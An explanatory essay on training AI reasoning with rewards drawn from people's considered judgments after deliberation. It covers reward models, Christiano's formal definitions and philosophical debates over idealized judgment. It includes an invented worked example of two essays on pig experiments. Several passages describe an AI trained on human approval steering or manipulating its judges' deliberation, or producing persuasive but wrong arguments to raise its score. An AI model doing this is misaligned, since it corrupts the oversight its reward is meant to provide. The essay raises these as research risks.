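# Humans' considered judgments after deliberation as a reward for AI reasoning

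## What it means to score AI reasoning by considered human judgment

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their output and adjusting the systems to make high-scoring output more likely. A machine can score a sum or a computer program by checking the answer, but nobody has an answer to check against when the task is to reason about whether an act is wrong. One proposal is to have people score such reasoning, but only after they have received relevant information, discussed the question with others and had time to think. This organised process is called deliberation, and the verdict a person reaches through it is a considered judgment.

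The proposal mainly concerns ethics, decision theory (the study of what it is rational to choose) and related areas of philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this matters in practice because advanced AI systems will keep meeting cases where it is unclear how human concepts apply. For example, he asks which ways of influencing people count as manipulative when the system can predict how they will respond to almost anything. He wants AI systems to extend the concept to such cases in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, so their training needs a way to tell good extensions from bad ones.

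### Questions without ground truth

Ground truth is an independently known correct answer that someone can check an output against. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls questions "conceptual" if they have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of settling them, but people can still make progress on them by weighing arguments. Its standard examples are free will, consciousness and the choice between ethical theories. Whether a fast algorithm exists for factoring large numbers is not a conceptual question, however hard it is, because a proof would settle it. Many questions are mixed. For example, logic can settle whether a set of requirements for a voting rule is consistent, but not which requirements a voting rule ought to meet.

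Decision theory has no answer key, even though choices have payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box holding a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the player would take both. If the game were run, players who took one box would leave richer. Defenders of taking both accept this, but reply that the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking the open box too always adds a thousand. The two sides disagree about what rationality requires, and records of payouts can't settle that disagreement.

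Ethical reasoning is even harder to check than forecasting. As Carlsmith points out, evaluators of forecasts can at least grade older or shorter-range predictions and learn something about the method. Ethics provides no such feedback. Moral opinion may change, and even converge, but that doesn't show it has converged on the right view. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. Two people who both hate cruelty and both want cures may extend those commitments differently. People may also care a good deal that the practice is extended their way, because it is theirs, without being able to state what their way is. So nobody can simply write down the rule for a machine to follow, but people can judge particular pieces of reasoning.

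### How a verdict becomes a reward

The reward is the number that training pushes an AI system to increase. When a program can check answers, the reward comes from that check. Otherwise, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments, usually choices between two answers to the same prompt, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They use a reward model because this last step needs far more scores than people could give.

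The usual way of fitting a reward model to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and supposes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If A's score is higher by 1, the rater prefers A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the predicted choices, because only the differences between scores matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute value.

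The meaning of a high reward depends on how the raters reached their judgments, although the formula includes neither that process nor whether the answers are true. If raters spend a minute on each pair of answers, a high reward means that people like the answer within a minute. If the same raters have a weekend, the same algorithm will train towards something else. The proposal works entirely by changing how raters reach their judgments. An early version of the idea appears in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which predicts that direct answers to questions about values will mostly reflect fast, heuristic judgment, and argues for aiming at a combination of fast and slow thinking instead.

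### Considered judgment and reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "considered judgment" for moral judgments that people make in conditions favourable to getting them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises these conditions as ability, opportunity and desire, meaning that the person is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from a particular answer. Such judgments are only the start of Rawls's method. Suppose someone is sure that tormenting a dog for fun wrongs the dog, but also believes that only beings capable of making agreements can be wronged. These beliefs conflict, so the person must revise one of them. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person has revised judgments and principles against each other until they agree. In the narrow version, the person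 adjusts their principles to fit the judgments they began with. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them and relevant background theory, and may give up any of their starting judgments. The encyclopedia calls the pure form of this "an impossibly demanding method", and Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) classes the preference rankings that developers already collect as considered moral judgments. This seems generous, because a rater with a minute and no briefing has little opportunity to judge well, even if they want to. Collecting judgments that meet Rawls's conditions is much more expensive, which is why the proposal comes in several versions.

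### Three versions of the proposal

The judge is the person, group or model whose verdict becomes the reward. In the most literal version, the judge is a group of real people who have deliberated, which takes a lot of time. Cooper and colleagues had experts rate critiques of philosophical arguments, and a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Even if every text had been short, their 1,458 ratings would have taken between 120 and 365 hours, and Cooper alone supplied 946 of the ratings. That was for careful reading, done mostly alone. Twelve people who spend two seven-hour days deliberating on a pair of essays use 168 hours. At that rate, 100,000 essays would take 8.4 million hours, or more than four thousand working years. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the people judged better at the end than at the start, or whether a different twelve people or a different briefing would have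 produced the opposite verdict.

Predicting a verdict takes far less human effort than deliberating to reach one. Developers run a limited number of deliberations, train a reward model on the results, and use it to score everything else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an extreme form in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, in which a person thinks for a few days about one question in a hundred and a machine predicts their answers to the rest. The post *human in the counterfactual loop* divides the possible failures of a strong predictor into errors of prediction and errors that the human overseer would have made anyway. It also mentions the advantage that a predicted human can think for longer than a real one. But nobody can check a prediction of what a panel would conclude after ten years, and the size of the prediction error becomes harder to know as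 the imagined reflection gets longer.

Models do make errors when predicting human judgments. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, a common exercise in philosophy. A model acting as judge accepted roughly twice as many counterexamples as human experts did, though its verdicts on individual items agreed moderately well with theirs. Training on expert ratings helps. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a model initially gave near-top marks to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert had rated nearly worthless. After training, it gave such marks to none. The researchers still expect problems once someone trains a second model to score well with this judge.

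The remaining version is idealized judgment, the verdict a person would reach under better conditions than any real deliberation provides. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a thought experiment in which a person answers after having unlimited time, access to all the world's knowledge, and their biases pointed out in a way that helps avoid them. Such a verdict can serve only as a standard for judging the verdicts that people can collect or predict. It is uncertain whether this standard is well defined. According to the same paper, people and cultures would probably still disagree under these conditions, and Carlsmith allows that different humans might endorse different ways of doing philosophy on reflection, which raises the question of whose reflection counts.

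Observing how people actually reason doesn't show how they would ideally reason, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* points out that if a study finds people consistently reasoning in some odd way about morality, one can conclude that moral reasoning works like that or that people are failing to reason properly, and the data cannot settle which. A predicted verdict is therefore a proxy for a real one, which is a proxy for an idealized one, which is in turn a proxy for the correct answer, if the question has one.

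Every version also requires someone to decide what the judge scores. Asking people whether they agree with an essay's conclusion would reward the AI for telling them what they already think. Cooper and colleagues instead ask for ratings of arguments, reasoning that people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a given objection to it is central, or that it misses the version under discussion. The philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, likewise wants philosophers to grade AI systems on skill rather than agreement. He also reports a rival plan from the researcher Carl Shulman to build AI systems with different habits of reasoning, see which habits do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust those habits on other questions. This plan needs no verdicts on philosophy, but it fails if philosophy depends on having the right starting intuitions,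 which success in physics or forecasting might not supply and which human judges can at least draw on directly if those intuitions are human ones.

### Two essays on pigs

Suppose an AI system writes two essays on Carlsmith's question. The essays and the scores here are invented.

The first essay supports the experiments. It opens with a child who needs a heart valve, explains how closely a pig's heart resembles a human one, and argues that a society which kills pigs for bacon can hardly object to using them to save lives. The prose is vivid and the conclusion is firm. The second essay opposes most of the experiments. It argues that what we may do to a creature depends on what it can suffer, and raises the question of why we would never do the same to a human infant with a similar capacity for pain. Two dense paragraphs address the reply that humans owe each other special loyalty. The essay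 explicitly leaves open whether an experiment that would save a very large number of people would be justified.

Twelve people spend five minutes alone with each essay and rate the quality of its reasoning from 0 to 10. They then spend a weekend considering both essays, with briefings from a surgeon, a veterinarian and two ethicists who disagree, and rate them again. A reward model trained on the results of a few hundred earlier weekends about other questions predicts the final ratings without seeing them.

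| | Essay for the experiments | Essay against most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rating | 8 | 5 |
| Rating after the weekend | 5 | 7 |
| Predicted rating | 7 | 6 |

On Saturday afternoon somebody notices that the first essay assumes, without argument, that eating pigs is acceptable. Even a reader who accepts this might still think that months of surgery are worse than slaughter. The first essay's score falls, while the second's rises as people work through its dense paragraphs and find the reasoning sound. The reward model fails to predict this reversal. In most of the weekends it was trained on, confident and well-written essays stayed ahead, and there were few cases in which people found a hidden assumption on the first afternoon. Its prediction for the first essay is lower than the quick rating, so it has learned something about deliberation, but it still wrongly ranks that essay above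 the second.

Training on the weekend scores would make the system write more like the second essay, while training on the quick or predicted scores would make it write more like the first. Developers who used the predicted scores could still sincerely describe their system as trained on considered judgment. The table has no row for idealized judgment because nobody could fill it in. Given another year, the group might have found a flaw in the comparison with infants and changed its mind again.

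### What the evidence has to settle

Deliberation may not always improve judgment. In the story above, the group changed its ranking because someone found a gap in an argument, but real groups also change their minds because the most confident member talks longest or because most members already leaned one way. Researchers can study whether deliberation helps by using ordinary people and ordinary texts, for example in deliberative polls, which survey a random sample before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. Because the proposal is meant for questions without an answer key, researchers can't count correct verdicts on those questions. They have to rely on indirect evidence, either from questions that do have known answers or from signs of better thinking, such as people knowing more, contradicting themselves less, or no longer being swayed by the order in which they read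 the cases.

The other question is whether deliberation still improves judgment when developers train the AI to win the verdict. The system that wrote the two pig essays had not yet been trained on this group's scores. After thousands of rounds of such training, its essays would have whatever features had raised the score. Those features might be better arguments, or they might be steering, which means raising one's score by changing how the judge deliberates without improving the answer. For example, an essay might contain a story so absorbing that the group spends all Saturday on it and never reaches the weak premise. A reader commented beneath Carlsmith's essay, "Human evaluations do not seem safe when subjected to superhuman optimization power." *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* observes that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from what humans call the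 best answer.

Even if deliberation ordinarily improves people's judgment, it may not do so when an AI has been trained to win their approval. If people judge essays better after a weekend of deliberation, but only when the AI that wrote them has not been trained this way, developers could use such panels to test a finished system but should not use them to train one. If the weekend does not improve judgment even without such training, five-minute ratings are just as good and cost almost nothing.

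## Formal definitions of considered judgment

Nobody could give the pig essays an idealized score, because it was unclear when the group's reflection would be finished. Christiano's Arbital essay defines when reflection is finished. Suppose a person had a list of answers to every possible question and could consult it while spending a few days on any one question. If they would always end up writing the answer already on the list, the list is their considered judgment.

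### The definition

Christiano treats questions and answers as computer files of at most one gigabyte each. A person has a few days to answer a question Q. They can write programs, run experiments, talk to a friend, or use a function J that immediately returns an answer to any question. At the end, they write their own answer. Christiano varies only Q and J, so the same person always begins the same few days in the same surroundings.

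R^J is the function that gives, for every question, the answer this person would write with J available. Suppose Q is whether surgeons may experiment on pigs. The person might ask J how much pain the surgery causes, which theories of moral status survive criticism, and what the best objection to their draft is, and then weigh the replies. Christiano regards R^J as an improved version of J, since the person has everything J offers and several days to check and combine it. J reflects the person's considered judgment when this process no longer changes anything:

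J = R^J

The equation has to hold for all questions at once, because the replies about pain and moral status must also be answers that the person would give after having J for a few days. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium, though unlike Rawls's, it is between a list of answers and the answers the person would write if they had the list.

### Why at least one solution exists

Mathematicians call such a J a fixed point, because the operation that turns J into R^J leaves it unchanged. If J must give definite answers, a fixed point may not exist. For example, a person might answer a certain yes-or-no question by asking J the same question and writing the opposite of J's answer, so the two could never match. Christiano therefore allows J to answer at random. If J returns "yes" with probability p, this person writes "yes" with probability 1 − p, and these are equal when p = 1/2.

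Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers the general case. It applies to bounded regions that include their edges and have no holes or dents. If a continuous function maps such a region into itself, at least one point stays where it is. For a single yes-or-no question, the region is the interval of probabilities from 0 to 1. A graph of the person's probability of "yes" against J's runs unbroken from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

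The gigabyte limit makes the number of possible questions and answers finite. A randomized J is then a finite list of probabilities, and the set of all such lists is compact and convex, as the theorem requires. If the person can consult J only a limited number of times, a slight change in J's probabilities only slightly changes the chance of each final answer, so the operation is continuous.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a fixed point, and it doesn't show that the point is any good. For example, the contrary person's considered judgment is a coin toss.

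### Chess, and a question passed on unchanged

The definition works especially well for chess. When asked whether White can force a win from a position with White to move, the person asks J about the position after each legal move and writes "yes" if J returns "yes" for any of them. When it is Black's turn, the person writes "yes" only if J returns "yes" for every resulting position. If the game is already over, they answer directly.

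Any J that satisfies J = R^J must be right about finished games, because the person answers those without help. It must then be right about positions one move from the end, then two moves, and so on back to the opening. The person needs to know the rules and be patient, but doesn't need to play well. If positions can repeat, two of them may depend on each other, and their verdicts can then be consistent without either being correct. The person therefore needs something like a move limit to make every chain of questions end.

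Suppose the question is whether a promise to a dead friend still binds. The person has no idea, so they ask J the same question and copy its reply. If J returns "yes" with probability p, the person writes "yes" with probability p, so the equation holds for every p. Any answer, even an irrelevant one, is a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but the definition doesn't determine which answer is correct here.

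The solution would be unique if the person sometimes thought independently. Suppose that they ignore J one time in ten, reaching "yes" in 70% of those cases, and otherwise copy J. Then p = 0.9p + 0.1 × 0.7, and the only solution is p = 0.7, which is just the person's unaided opinion. Consulting J improves on that opinion only if the person can turn the question into others that they are better at answering.

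Christiano restated the idea in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), where a man called Hugh can consult a machine that perfectly imitates Hugh consulting the same machine. A reader objected that this might have many fixed points, some of them weird. According to the reply, the process indeed has no unique result unless the chains of questions end, and someone has to rule out bad solutions. Another commenter suggested that Hugh split hard questions into smaller ones and keep track of how far he has divided them.

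Even a finite tree of questions can be huge. If each person has one day and can pass on ten questions, the people in ten levels spend more than a billion days thinking in total. One commenter guessed that this might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity. Another wondered how that could work when a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

Philosophical questions may also be hard to divide in this way. A person might ask J about infants to choose a theory of moral status, and ask J about moral status to decide about infants. This circularity is a normal part of Rawls's method, but it can give Christiano's definition several solutions.

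### Christiano's doubts

A four-year-old with access to their own considered judgment about political economy would probably do no better than with their first reaction, because they wouldn't know what to ask. Christiano worries that a wiser being might see adults the same way. He hopes that adults have instead reached what he calls universality, a level of ability above which a person can make up for their limits by asking questions such as how to approach a problem or which method to trust. With access to their considered judgment, an adult could probably play perfect chess, while the four-year-old would still play terribly. In philosophy, nobody can check whether adults have reached the necessary level. Christiano falls back on the claim that considered judgment would at least be much wiser than we are, but this doesn't settle how much authority it should have.

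Another doubt concerns answers that spread from one question to others. Suppose reading a certain text V would lead the person to give V as their answer to any question. If J returned V for every question, R^J would too, and V would count as the person's considered judgment about everything. Christiano thinks such an extreme case is unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without consulting J.

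A milder version of this objection is easier to believe. With J, a person can search all possible essays by splitting them into two groups, asking J for the best in each, and comparing the winners. A search this thorough may find an essay that is extremely persuasive but wrong. Christiano proposes checking every step, including by asking J whether merely looking at an answer would cause a mistake. He compares this to computing on unreliable hardware, where error correction works only if it removes errors faster than it adds them. He expects careful people could do this, but gives no proof. If they couldn't, he would restrict them to chains of questions that end.

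### Approximating J with a predictor

Nobody has J, so Christiano builds a substitute from a very strong predictor. The machine keeps a log of past questions and answers. To answer a new question, it adds the question to the log and predicts what comes next. On 1% of occasions, it also generates a random practice question, and the person spends a few days answering it, using the predictor's current answers in place of J. The practice question and the person's answer then go into the log. Ten thousand questions would require about a hundred real deliberations.

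If the predictor were perfect, its answers would satisfy J = R^J, because it would be predicting what a person writes after consulting that same predictor. The reward model in the pig example instead predicted the verdicts of people who had deliberated without its help.

A random file is almost always gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of random questions and wrong about every meaningful one. Also, someone who flipped 100,000 coins and got a sensible question about scientific method would suspect that the result wasn't chance, and might not answer as they normally would.

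Christiano fixes this by training the predictor to learn what real questions look like. A marker in the log shows whether the next task is to answer a question or to produce one. In each training round, the predictor produces a practice question and the person answers it. Half the time, the machine logs that question with its answer. The other half, it logs a question that someone actually put to J during the round. If the predictor learns well, its practice questions come to resemble the real ones, so accuracy on either kind implies accuracy on the other.

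Rare questions remain a problem because the predictor's accuracy is an average over all questions. If one question in ten thousand concerns experiments on animals, the predictor can get all of them wrong and lose only 0.01% of its overall accuracy. Christiano assumes an extremely good predictor and accepts that weaker ones would require many new ideas.

### Unlimited reflection and its problems

Christiano had already published a more extravagant definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to tell. Christiano's version places a mathematical model of a particular human brain in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power. The simulated person can make themselves comfortable, create colleagues and think for as long as they like. The process finally outputs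 a number, and the AI's goal is to act so that this number is high. The AI only has to reason about what the process would output, not run it. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

In the comments on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano acknowledged that someone who found themselves with apparently infinite computers would realise that they were hypothetical, and might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter's example showed that a perfectly precise definition can still give an AI no guidance. The example was a definition that contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. A search with unlimited computing power could still recover the brain,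 so the definition would pick out the same values, but an AI that couldn't break the code would be unable to work out from the definition even that torture is bad.

Christiano later said in *What is paul-boxing?* that other methods had mostly superseded his way of modelling the person. He thought the more important half of the proposal was specifying a favourable environment and seeing what someone does there, to find out what they would conclude.

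### Approval of actions

Reflection can be much shorter if people judge only the AI's next action. In *Approval directed agents*, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. *Abstract approval-direction* writes this as choosing the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), which is how good the operator would consider the action "upon reflection". Christiano switched to judging actions because judging a whole future might require people to understand billions of years of history and societies unlike any that exist. To judge an action well enough to guide the AI, they need to know only what the AI knows.

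In Christiano's example, a diamond is in one of two boxes, and the AI's evidence makes box A 70% likely. With enough reflection, people could learn where the diamond is, and they would approve of opening that box. But the AI can't predict what they would learn, so it estimates a 70% chance that they would approve of A and opens A. It would make the same choice if it were predicting the judgment of people who had only weighed the evidence it already has. Christiano therefore suggests asking what Hugh would conclude after a few hours, which leaves less room for his values to drift and allows real people to supply training data.

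A judge's ratings should reflect how much better or worse each action is, because a judge who only picks the best action can train an AI to take large risks for small gains. Suppose an AI, Arthur, chooses the action with the highest expected rating from a human judge, Hugh. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he crosses it, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for staying put and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but staying put has 0.999, so Arthur stays put.

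The diamond argument is less reassuring for philosophy. The AI might know a philosophical argument that people could not absorb in a week, even with AI help, and Christiano thinks it is a big open question whether such short reflection would leave them well enough informed. He also warns that an AI trained on these ratings would have an incentive to choose actions that distort the judgment of the people who look at them.

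*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), drawing on the researcher Abram Demski, defends the basic idea because the current standards of the human, Hugh, apply to a plan before the AI carries it out. A plan to brainwash Hugh therefore scores badly, even if he would be pleased afterwards. In practice, a learned model has to stand in for Hugh, and its judgments may differ from his. Hugh may also be unable to assess a plan that uses concepts he has never met.

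### Real people who go on deliberating

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) returns to long reflection but replaces the simulated thinker with real people. The paper is mainly about getting an AI to report what it knows, for example that someone has tampered with a camera. An appendix assumes this works and uses it to define a goal.

A person today can't evaluate the distant future, but can compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow. They will probably trust their affairs to a version who has eaten over one who has missed a meal. The version they choose is called H1. H1 then chooses H2 in the same way, H2 chooses H3, and so on for a long time. Anyone in the chain can also choose somebody wiser than their own future self. The AI predicts these choices and takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

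Christiano changed the 2012 definition because he doubted that an AI could reason about such an abstract process and worried that people in so strange a situation might reach bad conclusions. The new version relies on predictions about people living fairly normal lives. The AI has to keep them safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait, without needing to know what they will eventually decide about ethics. This leaves the AI with less to predict, but the procedure can't be used to score an essay about pigs this year.

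Small errors could accumulate as each person chooses the next. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people always make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow. Manipulation is harder to dismiss. In their example, someone who wants the world full of paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for you to watch. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful, and nothing in between looks wrong.

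They tentatively suggest considering all the other advertisements you might have seen, provided you had no strong preference among them beforehand. If nearly every other version of you rejects the paperclips, the AI should discount the one who wants them. This doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement worked. But they also describe a case where it fails. Suppose people can reason properly only in air like ours and slowly go mad in most other mixtures. Then most possible versions of you are mad, and the AI would discount the few who are sane. Comparing many deliberations about the pig essays would have the same problem, because a group with an unusual verdict might have been the only one misled or the only one to notice the weak premise.

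## Philosophical arguments about whether idealized judgment is a good standard

When two groups deliberate about the pig essays and disagree, we need some standard outside both groups to say which one went wrong. An obvious candidate is idealized judgment. The case for it has three premises:

1. Reflection removes errors of fact and logic.
2. People endorse the results of reflection.
3. Nobody has a better test.

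All three look plausible in everyday cases. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. If she understood this, she would probably change her mind and be glad she had. It is hard to think of a better guide to what is good for her than what she would want if she knew. Philosophical questions are harder, partly because people disagree about how an idealized verdict relates to the right answer.

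### Evidence of the right answer, or what makes it right

Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If experimenting on pigs is wrong, it would still be wrong if every careful thinker approved of it. For a realist, idealized judgment is evidence about these facts, but nobody can check it against an independent source. Reflection may make someone's beliefs fit together, but beliefs that fit together can still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who starts out certain that killing at random is morally required, and who might still believe it after reflecting. Defenders of reflective equilibrium compare this person to a scientist who follows proper procedure but refuses to give up creationism. The comparison only partly helps, because other scientists can use evidence to expose the creationist's mistakes, and ethics has no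 similar check.

Anti-realists deny that such independent facts exist. One anti-realist view, idealizing subjectivism, holds that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. A realist might agree that ideal judges value the right things, but would say they value them because the things are valuable, not the other way around. For the subjectivist, the idealized person's verdict can't be wrong, though actual people can still be wrong about what is good for them, as the woman was.

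The philosopher David Enoch objects that subjectivists, who think our attitudes make things valuable, have no good reason to idealize those attitudes. Sobel explains the argument by comparison with a watch. We keep its battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and a weak battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if our attitudes make things valuable, it is unclear why our present attitudes aren't good enough. Sobel replies that idealization lets people respond to what an option is really like, rather than to a mistaken picture of it. To find out carefully which ice cream someone likes best, we would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, even though their own liking decides the answer. *Normative Reasons* makes a similar comparison with colour, which might depend on how people see it and still require good conditions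 for judging it. Enoch rejected Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply works well for ice cream. It is less clear what a clean palate would be for someone who already understands both a pig's pain and a child's illness but still doesn't know how to weigh them.

The two readings also treat disagreement differently. If two equally careful groups reach opposite verdicts on a moral question, a realist will conclude that at least one is mistaken. A subjectivist can say that the answer differs between the groups, or that there is no definite answer.

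Wei Dai, a self-taught writer on AI and philosophy, has asked whether idealizing subjectivism is just a placeholder until people understand morality better. He points out that nobody now defines mathematical truth as whatever an idealized mathematician would believe, though this definition might once have been a useful stopgap. Carlsmith used to see idealizing subjectivism in roughly this way. He reasoned that if there are moral facts, reflection is still our best way of finding them, so we should reflect whichever theory is true. He later became more sceptical because he doubted that "reflect ideally" describes one definite procedure.

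### What information cannot settle

The first premise is true of mistakes about means. Someone who drinks petrol thinking it is gin only needs to learn what is in the glass. Carlsmith suspects that such examples make idealization look easier than it is. He imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its software. More information would make Clippy better at producing paperclips without changing its goal. But we could learn what Clippy values by reading the slot, so we wouldn't need to idealize it.

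Humans have no such slot. We have desires, loyalties, principles and intuitions that often conflict, and idealization has to turn them into consistent values. Information alone can't do this. An idealized judge of the pig essays might know exactly how much the animals suffer and how many children would survive, and still have to decide how far humans may favour their own kind. Carlsmith argues that if partial knowledge of the world can't determine what we should want for its own sake, complete knowledge can't either. Logic can't do it alone either, because it can show that two of someone's convictions are inconsistent but not which one to give up.

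A definition of idealized judgment therefore needs further conditions, such as empathy, vivid imagination, calm or freedom from bias. Choosing these conditions already involves value judgments. For example, philosophers often favour judgments made in a "cool hour", but a calm person may have stopped caring about the pigs. Anti-realists also find it hard to say what counts as a moral bias, because they think there is no independent moral truth for a bias to lead people away from.

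### Endorsement and path dependence

The second premise is ambiguous about when people have to endorse the result. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book and insight afterwards.

A person's later approval of how she reflected shows very little, because effective brainwashing would also leave her grateful for it. We could instead rely on her present opinion about how she ought to reflect, but it may be mistaken, and she may be as torn about methods of reflection as she is about ethics. Asking which method she would choose if she were idealized is circular, because we would first have to say how to idealize her.

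Her conclusions might also depend on the order in which she read things, a problem called path dependence. Two people, or two possible versions of one person, may eventually have all the same experiences and still end up with different values because the order was different. Carlsmith imagines meeting someone who loves the Stoics, moving to Delaware with her, reading Seneca and making libertarian friends. Had he met someone else first, he might have read Seneca later and disliked him. More time doesn't necessarily remove the difference, since early convictions affect how people judge later arguments. If the group judging the pig essays hears from the surgeon before the veterinarian, it might settle on a view it would never have reached in the opposite order, and it might keep that view however long it deliberates.

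An idealized self may become stranger as it learns more. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, computing something it can't explain to him. It says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and the idealized version warns that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He doubts that any fact settles whether it has discovered something precious or become an alien with a human past.

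He concludes that different idealizations can give different verdicts, and that choosing between them takes a judgment that idealization can't supply. He suggests treating idealized selves as advisers. Even if every idealization procedure turned someone into a villain, that person could still refuse to follow the villain's values.

Christiano agreed that idealization doesn't work as a definition of goodness, but defended it as a rule of thumb. He argued that we can often recognise slightly better conditions for thinking, such as the absence of any threat of extinction or destructive conflict, and trust people in those conditions to choose the next improvement. He accepted that the rule becomes much less useful once people have fixed the most obvious problems. Even an early improvement may favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others.

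Carlsmith also allows that his idealized selves might agree about a lot. Few plausible versions of him would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. If people would reject an argument under nearly every reasonable procedure for idealizing their judgment, it doesn't matter which of those procedures we choose. Idealized judgment is therefore a better standard for ruling out terrible reasoning than for ranking two serious essays. Reasonable procedures may produce different rankings of the pig essays, for example.

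### Human-like philosophy

In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith nevertheless wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because some of it, especially in ethics, may depend on contingent features of human psychology. For example, aliens who agreed with us about physics might extend the concept of honesty quite differently. Teaching an AI this kind of philosophy may therefore be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

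Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it. A sufficiently advanced AI would know how humans would extend their concepts to a new case, just as an anthropologist may know what a tribe would say without agreeing. He thinks the main difficulty is getting the AI to extend the concepts that way itself.

This is consistent with his doubts about idealization because he doesn't require the AI to match one perfect standard. Two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be honest whenever it matters. An AI with a somewhat alien idea of honesty, and a somewhat alien way of extending it, could also be honest whenever it matters. People also often get philosophical questions wrong without causing a permanent disaster.

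An AI has less room for error when it comes to manipulation, and even asking people for guidance can be a problem. Suppose the AI knows that we would approve of a plan explained one way and reject the same plan explained another way. It has to choose an explanation before it can find out what we think, and that choice may itself be manipulative. To choose well, it already needs something close to our own understanding of manipulation, including parts that we haven't worked out.

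Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy the AI should follow to the question of whose wishes it should serve, and leaves both open.

### Dai's objections and the replies

In 2018, Dai argued that human values may share a weakness with machine-learning systems. An image classifier can do well on ordinary photographs but fail on unusual ones, or on images that someone has altered slightly to fool it. He suspected that human judgment likewise works sensibly only in a small, poorly understood range of situations. An AI sincerely trying to help could take people outside that range by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt. If people asked it for moral arguments, it might find ones that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

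A commenter asked how someone's values could be wrong by their own standard, which is an especially hard question for anti-realists. Dai had no definitive answer, but thought some values are more arbitrary than others. If a cosmic ray hit someone's brain and gave them a new desire, we would hesitate to call that desire one of their real values. He thought an attitude someone happened to form in a completely alien situation might be similar.

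Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people can reason explicitly as well as react. He expected quick moral intuitions to fail badly in unfamiliar environments, but noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai answered that careful reasoning might reach the right conclusions only after a long time among friendly people, and perhaps only for the few especially good at it. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but both can be wrong in the same way, especially when someone wants a particular conclusion. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of humans already exploiting such weaknesses. Shah agreed on balance that there are probably persuasive arguments that are wrong, but thought researchers could leave the problem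 until later if they improved safety alongside AI capabilities.

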